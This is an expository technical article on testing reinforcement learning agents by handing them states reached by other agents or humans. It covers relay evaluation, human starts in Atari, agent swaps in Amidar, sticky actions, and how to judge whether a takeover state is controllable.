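# Testing reinforcement learning agents from states reached by other agents

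## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by having it try actions in an environment, collect a numerical reward and adjust itself to collect more. Researchers usually test the trained agent by running it from the start of the task. Less commonly, they let a different agent begin the task, then give control to the agent being tested partway through.

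Suppose two controllers have separately learned to walk the same simulated two-legged robot, and each can keep it walking until the simulation ends. The first controller walks the robot for a few seconds. The second then takes over mid-stride, with one foot in the air and the torso leaning, and either keeps the robot walking or lets it fall. The body, the ground and the task are the same as in the second controller's training. The only difference is that another controller brought the robot to this position.

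The second controller is the test agent, the first is the stranger agent, and the position in which control passes is the takeover state. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ran this test on 160 agents and named it relay evaluation. On one simulated robot, agents that failed from about 4% of their own states failed from about 82% of the states borrowed from other agents, even though all the agents were trained with the same method. An ordinary test adds very little to what an agent meets during training, which helps explain how both figures can be true of the same agents.

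### States, actions and returns

The walking robot is a standard research task called Walker2d. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* documentation describes a flat body of seven parts (a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet) with six joints. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and velocities of the body parts. By default, the agent receives 17 of these numbers, all except how far the robot has moved along the track. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints.

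After each action, the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and gives a reward of one point for being upright, plus the forward speed, minus a very small penalty for large torques. An episode, which is one run of the task, ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or if the torso tips more than one radian (about 57 degrees) from upright. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

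Lan and colleagues write a task of this kind as M = ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀⟩, a structure known as a Markov decision process:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the transition function, gives the probability that action aₜ in state sₜ leads to state sₜ₊₁.
- R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for that action in that state.
- d₀ is the initial state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode starts in any particular state.

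For the walker, d₀ is concentrated around a single state. The robot starts standing with its torso at a height of 1.25, and the simulator shifts each initial position and velocity at random by at most 0.005.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The takeover state therefore contains everything that affects what the robot can do next, so if a test agent falls, the reason is not that it lacks information about the first half of the run.

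A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies return a single action, and others return a probability for each possible action. In the experiments described here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, and so on until the episode ends. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. A walker that stands still for the full 1,000 steps has a return of about 1,000, while one that travels at three metres per second without falling has a return of about 4,000. During training, most methods use a discounted return, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1.

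### Agents collect their own training data

An image classifier is trained on a fixed set of pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data by acting. It records what happens, updates its policy on that record and acts again, so each policy produces the data used to train the next one. For example, a walking agent that never learns to lean backwards while running gathers almost no experience of doing so. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave this dependence as one reason why the usual division into training and test data works poorly in reinforcement learning.

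Training methods differ in how much of the record they keep. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, keeps the least. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of steps, optimises over that batch several times, and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. Methods like this, which learn only from the current policy's data, are called on-policy. PPO also limits how far the policy moves on each batch. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion (20% in the setting that did best in the paper's comparison), the objective gives no further gain for moving it in the same direction.

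The other two methods depend on a quantity called a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its own policy from then on. For a walker in mid-stride, each possible combination of torques has its Q-value, low for a combination that will end in a fall and high for one that leads into a good next step. Nobody can look these values up, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them from the relation

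Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward received, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy takes there, and E an average over what may happen. The critic shifts its estimate for the present step towards the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. Because estimates rest on other estimates, errors can build up. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, pointed out that each update reduces the error only on the small batch it uses and guarantees nothing outside that batch. For a state far from anything in the agent's experience the critic still returns a number, but no data has ever corrected it.

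Fujimoto and colleagues proposed twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because training a policy to maximize estimates also favors actions whose estimates are too high by mistake. It updates the policy once for every two updates of the critics. TD3 is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not take. It stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

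*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm, SAC, that is also off-policy and keeps a replay buffer, but its objective adds α · H(π(· | s)) to the reward at each step. H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the available actions, and α is the weight given to that entropy. This objective favours acting as randomly as possible without giving up too much reward. The agent therefore explores more widely during training, and when two actions look equally good, it gives them equal probability instead of committing to one.

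TD3 and PPO still appear in recent research. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes TD3 in work on controlling physical systems, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO in training language models.

An off-policy agent's replay buffer could in principle hold transitions from any agent, but in standard training it holds only the agent's own, collected by earlier versions of its policy. These include much unskilled early behavior, and Fujimoto and colleagues even began each run with purely random actions. But the buffer may not keep these early transitions for long. Lan and colleagues trained their SAC agents for three million steps with a buffer of one million, so by the end the buffer had discarded the first two thirds of each agent's history. SAC's entropy term makes the agent visit a wider range of states around its usual path, but does not give it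 experience of the paths that other agents follow.

### Why two runs of one method diverge

A random seed is a number that fixes all the random draws in a program. In a training run, those draws typically include the network's initial parameters, the small shifts in the starting state and the noise that makes the agent explore. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents training software for the Gazebo robot simulator, reports that five training runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced policies with identical parameters. When each of the five runs used a different seed, no two policies matched, and the final return varied by about 7% around its average.

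Agents with different parameters can behave alike, but the training loop can amplify small differences between them. For example, one walker may by chance receive slightly more reward in an early episode while leaning forward. The update makes leaning more likely, so the next batch of data contains more of it, and the policy becomes better at walking in that posture than in any other. A second walker, trained with another seed, may develop an upright gait in the same way. The reward depends on speed and not falling, so if both gaits are about equally fast, it does not push the two agents towards the same one.

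Agents also get stuck in behaviors that earn moderate returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) described a simulated swimmer that could collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly. They also trained ten agents on a running robot called HalfCheetah, with identical settings apart from the seed, and averaged them in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed by far more than expected by chance (p = 0.0016). One split of ten runs is weak evidence for any exact figure, but it shows that results from a few seeds can be misleading about how well a method performs.

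Those comparisons concern returns, but agents with nearly equal returns can spend their time in quite different parts of S. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that SAC reaches very similar returns from one seed to the next, yet Lan and colleagues found differences in how their SAC agents behaved on Humanoid, a more complicated two-legged robot. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in one fixed posture, and the posture differed from agent to agent. They also took the two best Humanoid agents from each of SAC, TD3 and PPO, sampled 5,000 states from each agent's runs and used t-SNE to plot them all on one two-dimensional map. The six sets of states hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same method. Because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, the postures are perhaps the more convincing evidence.

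### Ordinary evaluation

Researchers usually evaluate an agent by running it from the task's normal starting states and averaging the return. Fujimoto and colleagues did this every 5,000 training steps, over ten episodes, with exploration noise switched off. Haarnoja and colleagues ran one episode every 1,000 steps and had SAC take the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling from it. Removing this randomness makes sense if the aim is to measure how well the agent can do, but the test then covers a narrower range of states than training, because random actions no longer push the agent off its usual path.

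The states in such a test come about as follows. The environment draws s₀ from d₀. The agent picks a₀ according to π, and the transition function produces s₁. The agent picks a₁, which leads to s₂, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole trajectory:

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The initial distribution determines only the first state of an episode, and the policy influences every state after that. In an environment with random events, chance also affects each next state. The Walker2d simulator adds no randomness after an episode starts, so if the policy always returns the same action in the same state, s₀ and π determine the rest of the episode. Ten full episodes contain ten starting states, all nearly alike, and 10,000 later states that the agent under test reached through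 its own actions.

Witty and colleagues define an agent's on-policy states as those it is likely to reach by following its own policy from the normal start. They call good performance in these states "repetition", the weakest form of generalisation they distinguish. The name understates the skill a little, since walking for 1,000 steps without a fall takes real control of the body. But a competent gait also tends to correct small disturbances and return the robot to the same cycle of positions, so the better an agent walks, the fewer kinds of state it is likely to encounter in its own test. Held-out testing starts the agent on levels, seeds or settings withheld from training, but the agent still chooses its own actions from the start of the run.

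### Starting from a saved state

Testing an agent from any other state requires putting it there, which is easy in a simulator. The state of a simulated robot is a list of numbers in the computer's memory. A program can copy the list at any moment, write it back later and continue the simulation from that point. This is called resetting to a saved state. Walker2d runs on a physics engine called MuJoCo. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, two simulations with the same complete state will produce identical results at the next step.

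To replay a run exactly, a program must restore the complete state, including values left over from the previous step's calculations. If it omits them, tiny discrepancies can grow until the two runs diverge. These discrepancies matter less in a takeover, because the test agent doesn't have to reproduce what the stranger agent would have done next. But both agents must control the same body, because changing the robot's model makes its saved states invalid, according to ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*.

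Researchers used resets of this kind for other purposes well before relay evaluation. To measure the error in a critic's estimates, Fujimoto and colleagues started the current policy from states in its own replay buffer and averaged the returns it earned over 1,000 episodes. Ordinary episodes also begin with a reset, to a state drawn from d₀, so relay evaluation needs no new mechanism. It replaces d₀ with a collection of states saved from stranger agents' runs and leaves S, A, T and R unchanged. A physical robot can't be reset to a saved state this way, so the first controller has to move it into position and the second has to take over while it is moving.

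## Earlier tests that started agents from human or other agents' play

Researchers were starting agents partway through someone else's run well before relay evaluation. By 2015, groups that trained agents on Atari video games were testing them from positions that human players had reached. They worried that an agent could earn a high score from memory alone because the games never varied. In 2018, Witty and colleagues used positions that other trained agents had reached.

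### Memorised games and the Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment is a program that lets an agent play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and tries to raise the score. Many agents in this research are based on the deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values from the screen and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

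The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, and the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment added none. Every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well with an open-loop policy, finding one good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it without using the screen. Most real tasks require a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action in response to the current state.

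To show how far memory alone could go, Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit the lack of randomness. It works as follows:

1. The Brute keeps a tree of every game it has played. Each node is a complete history h, meaning all the actions and screens since the start of the game, and each branch is an action it has tried from there.
2. When a game ends, the Brute works back from the last node to the first and updates the value of each action it took: q̂(h, a) = r + γ · max_b q̂(h′, b). Here r is the reward, h′ is the history that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions b available next. An action it has never tried has a value of minus infinity.
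3. In the next game it follows the highest values, with an occasional random action in case there is something better.

Because the environment is deterministic, trying an action once is enough to show what it does. Each value in the tree comes from a score that the Brute has obtained and can obtain again. The algorithm cannot generalise, and it treats two different histories as unrelated even if they lead to exactly the same screen.

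Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames. It scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, and much less than DQN on Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. They also cite an earlier comparison, using a different procedure, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. So a good Atari score was weak evidence that an agent could respond to a situation it had not met before.

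### Human starts

DQN's developers had already taken a small precaution by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each test game. This changes some games very little, and according to Machado and colleagues, it makes no difference in Freeway.

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept this as their normal test and added a harder one called human starts. They were introducing Gorila, a version of DQN that learns from 100 copies of a game running in parallel, and wanted to test it in states it might not have trained on. For each of 49 games, they sampled 100 starting points from the play of a professional human games player. The human was thus the stranger agent, and each starting point was a takeover state.

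The agent played on from each point until the game ended or the clock reached 30 minutes, including the time the human had already used. Nair and colleagues counted only the points the agent itself won and averaged them over the 100 starts. They then put the games on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On this scale, an agent that picks random actions scores 0 and the professional scores 100. The random agent played from the same starting states as the trained one, so the scale partly adjusts for how easy or hard those states are.

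Across the 49 games in their tables, DQN's median score is 93.5% from normal starts and 47.5% from human starts. Gorila's median falls less, from 96.4% to 71.3%. These medians should be read with some caution because the two tests differed in more than the starting state. Games from normal starts stopped after five minutes, while games from human starts stopped after 30. The human reference score also changed. In Seaquest, the professional scored 20,182 in the normal-start test and 40,426 in the human-start test, so DQN's percentage would have roughly halved even if it had earned the same number of points in both.

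Raw scores avoid the problem with the human reference. The table compares DQN with the random agent on five games.

| Game | DQN, normal starts | Random agent, normal starts | DQN, human starts | Random agent, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.9 | −20.7 | 16.2 | −18.0 |
| Breakout | 401 | 1.7 | 304 | 1.6 |
| Tutankham | 187 | 11 | 32 | 13 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 33 | 831 | 475 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 564 | 246 | 804 |

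DQN kept most of its skill in Pong and Breakout but lost nearly all of it in the other three games. In Wizard of Wor it did worse than random play. Across all 49 games, it did worse than random play on seven from human starts and on none from normal starts. Something about the human's positions made DQN's learned behaviour useless or harmful in those seven games. A shortage of points left to win can't easily explain the result, because the random agent faced the same shortage.

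Gorila outscored DQN on 31 games from normal starts and on 41 from human starts. Nair and colleagues suggested that its 100 parallel players had reached many more states during training. That seems plausible, although the two systems also differed in how they computed and applied their updates.

Other groups at Google DeepMind soon took up the test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) used it as an extra check on an improved version of DQN. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) used it as the main measure to compare its new agents with earlier ones on 57 games.

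In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to DQN in one agent and tested it from both normal and human starts. They wrote that the difference between the two scores indicates how far the agent has overfitted to its own trajectories. According to the figures in *Observe and Look Further* (2018), Rainbow's median score was 231% from normal starts and between 153% and 159% from human starts. Rainbow was much stronger than DQN, but its median score was still about a third lower when a human played the opening.

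### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues reviewed human starts along with several other remedies. They credited human starts with putting an agent in very different situations while leaving it in full control of its actions, but they also had two objections.

One objection was that the game remains deterministic after the starting state, so an algorithm like the Brute can still do well by memorising a sequence of actions for each start. This matters if the agent can practise from the same starts. The objection is weaker for Nair and colleagues' results, because their agents started from the human positions only in the test, where a memorised sequence would have been of little help.

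The other objection was that it is difficult to choose starting states that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias. Scores from different starts also may not be comparable. An agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late in the game.

They recommended changing the game itself, with a method they called sticky actions. At each time step the emulator may ignore the agent's new choice and repeat the previous action. If the agent chooses a, the action that takes effect is

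Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25, so an old action can persist for several frames, but the chance that it lasts three extra frames is only 1 in 64.

They preferred sticky actions to replacing some of the agent's choices with random actions, because a single random move can be fatal. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent that is about to land at the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the game will very probably stop repeating the jump command before it lands. Sticky actions also apply throughout the game, need no human data and produce results that other researchers can reproduce.

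Machado and colleagues then repeated their five-game experiment with sticky actions switched on.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

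The Brute lost more than half its score on every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Sticky actions expose an agent that depends on exact repetition, but DQN had also trained with them, so it had plenty of practice at recovering from a repeated move. A repeated move pushes the agent slightly off its usual path, and its own policy then decides where it goes next. A human's opening can leave the agent in a state that its policy would hardly ever reach, even with sticky actions, so an agent could pass one test and fail the other. DQN's results are consistent with this, but the comparison is not clean because the DQN agents that did badly from human starts had trained without sticky actions.

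### Agent swaps in Amidar

Witty and colleagues placed human starts within a more general account of the states an agent might face. They sorted the states of a task according to who can reach them from the normal start. If π is the policy under test and α is a small positive probability, then:

- **On-policy states**, already described, are those that π reaches with probability greater than α.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy reaches with probability greater than α, but π does not.
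- **Unreachable states** are valid states of the task that no policy reaches with probability greater than α.

They illustrate this with a small grid. The agent starts partway up the left-hand edge, and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. A square further along is on-policy if the agent's own policy leads there and off-policy if only another agent would go there. The top left corner is unreachable because the agent cannot move up without also moving right, although an agent placed there could still get to the goal.

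Witty and colleagues call good performance in off-policy states "interpolation" and good performance in unreachable states "extrapolation". Both require two conditions to hold for every such state s and every action a:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

Here q̂ is the agent's estimate of its return, q_π is the return it actually gets, q\* is the return under the best possible policy, and δ and β are small. An agent can fail by misjudging its return or by getting a much lower return than it could. Since q\* is usually unknown, they recorded the total reward after the agent took control and the error in its value estimate.

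Witty and colleagues proposed agent swaps as an alternative to human starts for producing off-policy states. In an agent swap, the agent under test starts midway through another agent's trajectory. Witty and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used trained agents this way to evaluate generalisation. Agent swaps are easier to run on a large scale than human starts because they need no human players. They also avoid the problem that people may play for novelty or fun instead of the score.

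They tried these methods on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a board made of 88 line segments and earns reward for each segment the first time it travels along it. Five enemies patrol the board, and touching one ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, so that they could edit its state directly. The agents were improved versions of DQN, and the off-policy states came from three sources:

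- **Agent swaps.** Five trained agents served as stranger agents. One was the standard agent and another had begun each training episode with 50 random actions. The other three had smaller networks: one with half the usual channels in its convolutional layers (the layers that process the image), one with two of these layers instead of three, and one with 256 units in its fully connected layer. When one of the five was itself the test agent, only the other four supplied states.
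- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues randomly chose 75 of the recordings that lasted more than 1,000 steps.
- **Random actions.** The test agent played for itself, then took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming normal play.

In each case the takeover, or the burst of random actions, came after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps.

They made unreachable states by editing the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player on a random tile at a safe distance from the enemies.

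The worst failures came from these edits, not the swaps. When the player started on a random tile or with some segments already filled in, the agent mostly stayed in place and often lost without completing a segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

A low score could also mean that the edited game was harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each edited version. Those trained with random starting tiles earned 90% of the standard agent's normal reward, and those trained with filled segments earned 77%. Good play was therefore possible in both versions, so their starting states were generally controllable, meaning that some policy can do well from them. The check was less helpful for the version with missing enemies, where even the agent trained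 on it earned only 14%.

The standard agent also overestimated how well it would do in every off-policy and unreachable condition. In normal play, its errors were small and about evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Conditions with larger overestimates tended to have lower rewards. The agent's value estimates would have been a poor way to detect trouble, because they were too high in the conditions where it played badly.

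A result from van Hasselt and colleagues suggests one reason. They proved that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in the agent's estimates of their values average to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). With Amidar's five actions, that is half the root-mean-square error. An agent that values a state by its highest action estimate will therefore tend to overestimate unfamiliar states, where its estimates are likely to be least accurate. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that performance was worst in states where the activity of the network's last layer was least like its activity on the training data.

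More varied starts helped more than the other training changes tested. The agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions beat the standard agent in every condition, and it earned nearly twice as much reward from human starts and in all the edited games. When one enemy was out of position, it did nearly as well as an agent trained only on that version of the game. Smaller fully connected layers also helped somewhat. Training for longer raised the normal score but slightly reduced generalisation.

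These experiments are limited as evidence about strangers because all five stranger agents were variants of one algorithm, trained on one game. Witty and colleagues expected the agents to behave differently enough to produce off-policy states, but warned that such differences may be hard to measure. If two agents take nearly the same route around the board, swapping them is close to an ordinary test, and a good result means little. This may partly explain why the swaps did less damage than the edits.

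The other limit is that a state from another agent's play differs from the test agent's own states in many ways at once. After 500 steps, the player is in a different place and different segments are full. If the test agent then fails, it's unclear which difference was responsible. Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game so they could isolate the cause by editing a single feature. But no player could have reached some of the edited states, so a failure there may never arise in actual play.

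### What became standard practice

Evaluation on Atari games mostly followed Machado and colleagues' advice. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google software framework of the same name that turned on sticky actions by default. In the paper's tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still outscored DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed a full set of testing rules called SABER. It requires sticky actions and a fixed starting state for each game, which rules out human starts.

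Toromanoff and colleagues also retested Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' recommendations, this time on a scale where 100% is the human world record. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. This fall does not measure how much Rainbow had relied on memorised play, because the recommendations did more than add sticky actions. The agent was also no longer told when it lost a life, and it had to choose from all 18 joystick actions.

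Other researchers dealt with overfitting by changing the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues objected to the custom of training and testing agents in the same environments. They built CoinRun, a game that generates its levels automatically, and tested agents on held-out levels, without borrowing states from other agents. Agents overfitted even to surprisingly large sets of training levels. In 2023, relay evaluation used borrowed states again, but measured how often simulated robots fail after a takeover instead of using Atari scores.

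## Which borrowed states make a fair test

If a stranger agent hands over a robot that is already toppling too far for any controller to save, the fall is not evidence against the test agent. Witty and colleagues faced the same problem with their edited versions of Amidar. Relay evaluation therefore needs takeover states from which success is still possible, and a way to recognise them without knowing what the best possible controller would do.

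### What makes a state controllable

Informally, a state is controllable if some policy can do well from it. Nobody can try every policy, so Lan and colleagues' formal definition relies on something a researcher can observe. A state s is controllable if there is a trajectory of length T in which

- sₜ = s at some step t,
- the return r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} is high, and
- t ≤ T − L, where L is the number of steps the test agent must survive after taking over.

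The first condition means that the state came up in an actual run, which rules out impossible positions, such as a foot below the floor. *MDPFuzz* (2021) is a tool that looks for crashes by altering the situation a controller starts in. It doesn't alter later states because changing one can make it inconsistent with the states around it. A state copied whole from a run doesn't have this problem.

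The second condition means that the run went well by the task's own standard. To meet it, Lan and colleagues run each stranger agent many times and keep its highest-return runs. A poorly trained agent's best runs can still be bad, so the stranger agents must also be well trained.

The third condition means that the stranger agent lasted at least L more steps. Lan and colleagues mainly used L = 500, and a full run lasts 1,000 steps, so the latest possible takeover is at step 500. If a stranger agent falls at step 900, the latest takeover is at step 400, which excludes the moments just before the fall. The condition also leaves the test agent enough time to finish. L is a compromise, since a small value misses slow failures and a large one confines the test to the early part of each run.

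### Hard cases for the definition

The definition requires only one good trajectory, which is too weak a test if the environment is random. Suppose gusts of wind hit the robot, and from a certain state every possible policy falls nine times out of ten. A stranger agent that passes through this state 100 times will complete about ten runs, and selecting for high returns will keep those ten. The state then counts as controllable, and a test agent that falls 90% of the time from it looks bad even though no policy could do better. Lan and colleagues do not discuss this case. It hardly affects their experiments, because their simulator adds no randomness after the start, so one successful run proves that a successful sequence of actions exists.

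A stricter standard comes from research on medical treatment. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a rescue state as one from which a good outcome is reachable with probability one. At every later step, some treatment leads either to another rescue state or to the good outcome. Many random tasks have few such states. An intermediate standard, which Lan and colleagues do not propose, would be

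max over π of P(π survives L steps from s) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε. A researcher could restart the stranger agent many times from s and count how often it survives. If it nearly always does, the state passes. If it often fails, the question stays open, because some other policy might do better.

Even without randomness, only a specialist may be able to recover from a given state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for one policy, from which that policy has no chance of reaching the goal, from a dead end for every policy. Lan and colleagues' definition is meant to exclude only the second kind. Under it, a state that one policy in a thousand can recover from is just as controllable as one that almost any policy can handle.

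Some of their Humanoid states may be of this kind. They came from SA-PPO, a version of PPO trained to withstand small errors in what the agent observes. The SA-PPO agents failed from only about one in 800 of their own states, while every group of test agents, including other SA-PPO agents, failed from more than three quarters of those states on average. Lan and colleagues hold that an agent that has mastered a task should cope with any controllable state, so by their standard these are real failures. That standard seems too strict for many practical purposes, just as it would be too strict to call most drivers incompetent because they can't control a skid that a rally driver can.

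The definition also counts rewards earned before the takeover. In a video game, the stranger agent could win most of its points early and then get stuck in a closed room. The return would be high and many steps would remain, but the test agent would have no points left to win. This doesn't matter if failure means falling or dying, because the third condition guarantees that the stranger agent survived. If failure means a low score, it is better to use the reward earned after the takeover, rₜ + … + r_{t+L−1}.

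In their training method, Lan and colleagues similarly score each state by the sum of the next 50 rewards. They do this to address the reverse problem, in which an exploring agent may reach good states early but then try a bad action and finish with a low return. They note that tasks with sparse rewards might need a different score.

The results suggest that early rewards did not distort the test. In Humanoid, the SAC stranger agents earned an average of 2,829 over the 500 steps after takeover states where SAC test agents failed, and 2,743 after those where they succeeded. On Walker2d the figures were 3,139 and 2,979. So the test agents were not failing in places where the stranger agents' runs had gone bad. If anything, the harder states came from slightly better runs, perhaps because a fast-moving robot is more difficult to take over.

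A state may be recoverable even if no stranger agent visits it. A good walker rarely stumbles, so its runs contain few positions from which a robot could recover after a stumble. A low failure rate gives no information about those positions. Lan and colleagues list the search for unexplored controllable states as an open problem. Their formal definition is also narrower than the informal one because it requires a trajectory to begin at a normal start, which excludes places like the unreachable corner of Witty and colleagues' grid.

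*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gets its test states from a search program instead of relying on other agents' habits. The program tries actions one after another, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a run that completes the task. The states it backs up to become test states, since a wrong action there leads to danger. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) objects that such a run may be hard to find and may not lead to every dangerous situation.

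Even the states that stranger agents visit are unevenly spread. In *Snapshot Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained new agents from the saved states of older ones. They noticed that a one-legged hopping robot soon settles into a repeating cycle, so a random sample contains many near-copies of the same few positions and little from the start of the run. They grouped the states by the older agent's Q-values and drew equally from each group. Relay evaluation could do the same, since hundreds of takeover states may otherwise amount to far fewer separate tests.

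### What the reference failure rate establishes

The reference failure rate is how often stranger agents fail when they continue from their own states. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 0% to 3.9%, depending on the robot and the training method. They conclude from these low rates that the states are controllable, which is correct under their definition because at least one policy, the stranger agent's own, can continue from them. But that policy has had more practice with these positions than any other. The rates could be this low even if no other competent controller could continue from the same states.

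An average failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across states. A rate of 4% could mean that the stranger agent fails once in 25 attempts from every state, or that it always fails from one state in 25. In the second case, the researcher should drop the states from which it always fails. Restarting each stranger agent several times from each state would distinguish the two cases.

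The nonzero rate is slightly puzzling. MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, so a stranger agent that chooses its actions without randomness should repeat its original run when restarted from an exactly restored state. By the third condition, that run lasted at least L more steps. A failure therefore points to random action choices or imperfect restoration, unless the figure comes from ordinary runs. Lan and colleagues do not say whether it does, but they also give 3.9% as the PPO agents' failure rate in regular testing on Humanoid. The source of the figure matters because only a restart checks that saving and restoring the state works.

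Success by a third agent, trained separately from both the test agent and the stranger agent, would be better evidence that a failure was avoidable. Lan and colleagues tested many agents on the same states, so their averages can be used for a rough version of this check. On Walker2d states borrowed from PPO agents, SAC agents failed 14.5% of the time and other PPO agents 70.1%. The states from which every SAC agent failed can make up at most 14.5% of the total, since a larger share would have pushed the SAC average above 14.5%. At least 79% of the PPO agents' failures therefore happened in states that some SAC agent survived, so most of those failures were avoidable by an agent that had not produced the state.

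The same calculation does little to show that the SA-PPO states on Humanoid are a fair test, because all the standard agents did badly from them. However, agents trained with Self-Trajectory Augmentation, Lan and colleagues' own remedy, failed from only about a quarter of these states, so some controller can succeed from at least about three quarters of them.

Software testers call the same difficulty the bug confirmation problem, which *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as finding avoidable failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes two approaches, one of which counts a policy as having a bug if another policy does better from the same situation. To avoid constructing that other policy, testers use rules of thumb from automated planning to estimate what is achievable. This has so far required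 a deterministic environment whose workings are fully known.

The other approach makes the situation easier. A policy that solves the original problem but fails the easier one has a bug. *Gimitest* (2026) reduced the starting angle of a pole balanced on a cart and found over 100 such bugs. The argument depends on the new problem being easier, which is less obvious when a body is already moving. A pole that leans right while swinging left may be harder to catch if it starts closer to upright, because it will swing past vertical sooner. For a walking robot in mid-stride, it is hard to tell which change would make the state easier, so a third agent seems the more practical check.

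### What the test has to transfer

A takeover state that was controllable in the original run may become uncontrollable if the testing program copies only part of it. The test agent then fails because of an error in the test, which makes the result a false failure.

A fair test requires, at minimum, the full physical state. According to MuJoCo's manual, this includes positions, velocities, the internal activation of any muscle-like actuators, stored samples for delayed sensors or controls, the simulated time and the state of any plug-ins. If a program saves a running walker's joint positions but not its velocities, the restored robot leans forward with one foot in the air, as before, but lacks the momentum that would have carried it onto that foot. It may fall whatever the test agent does. Some quantities must also be recalculated from the restored values, and ubi-coro advises doing this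 after every restore, then reading the state back and comparing it with the saved copy. This comparison checks that the saved values were restored correctly, but it cannot detect values that were never saved.

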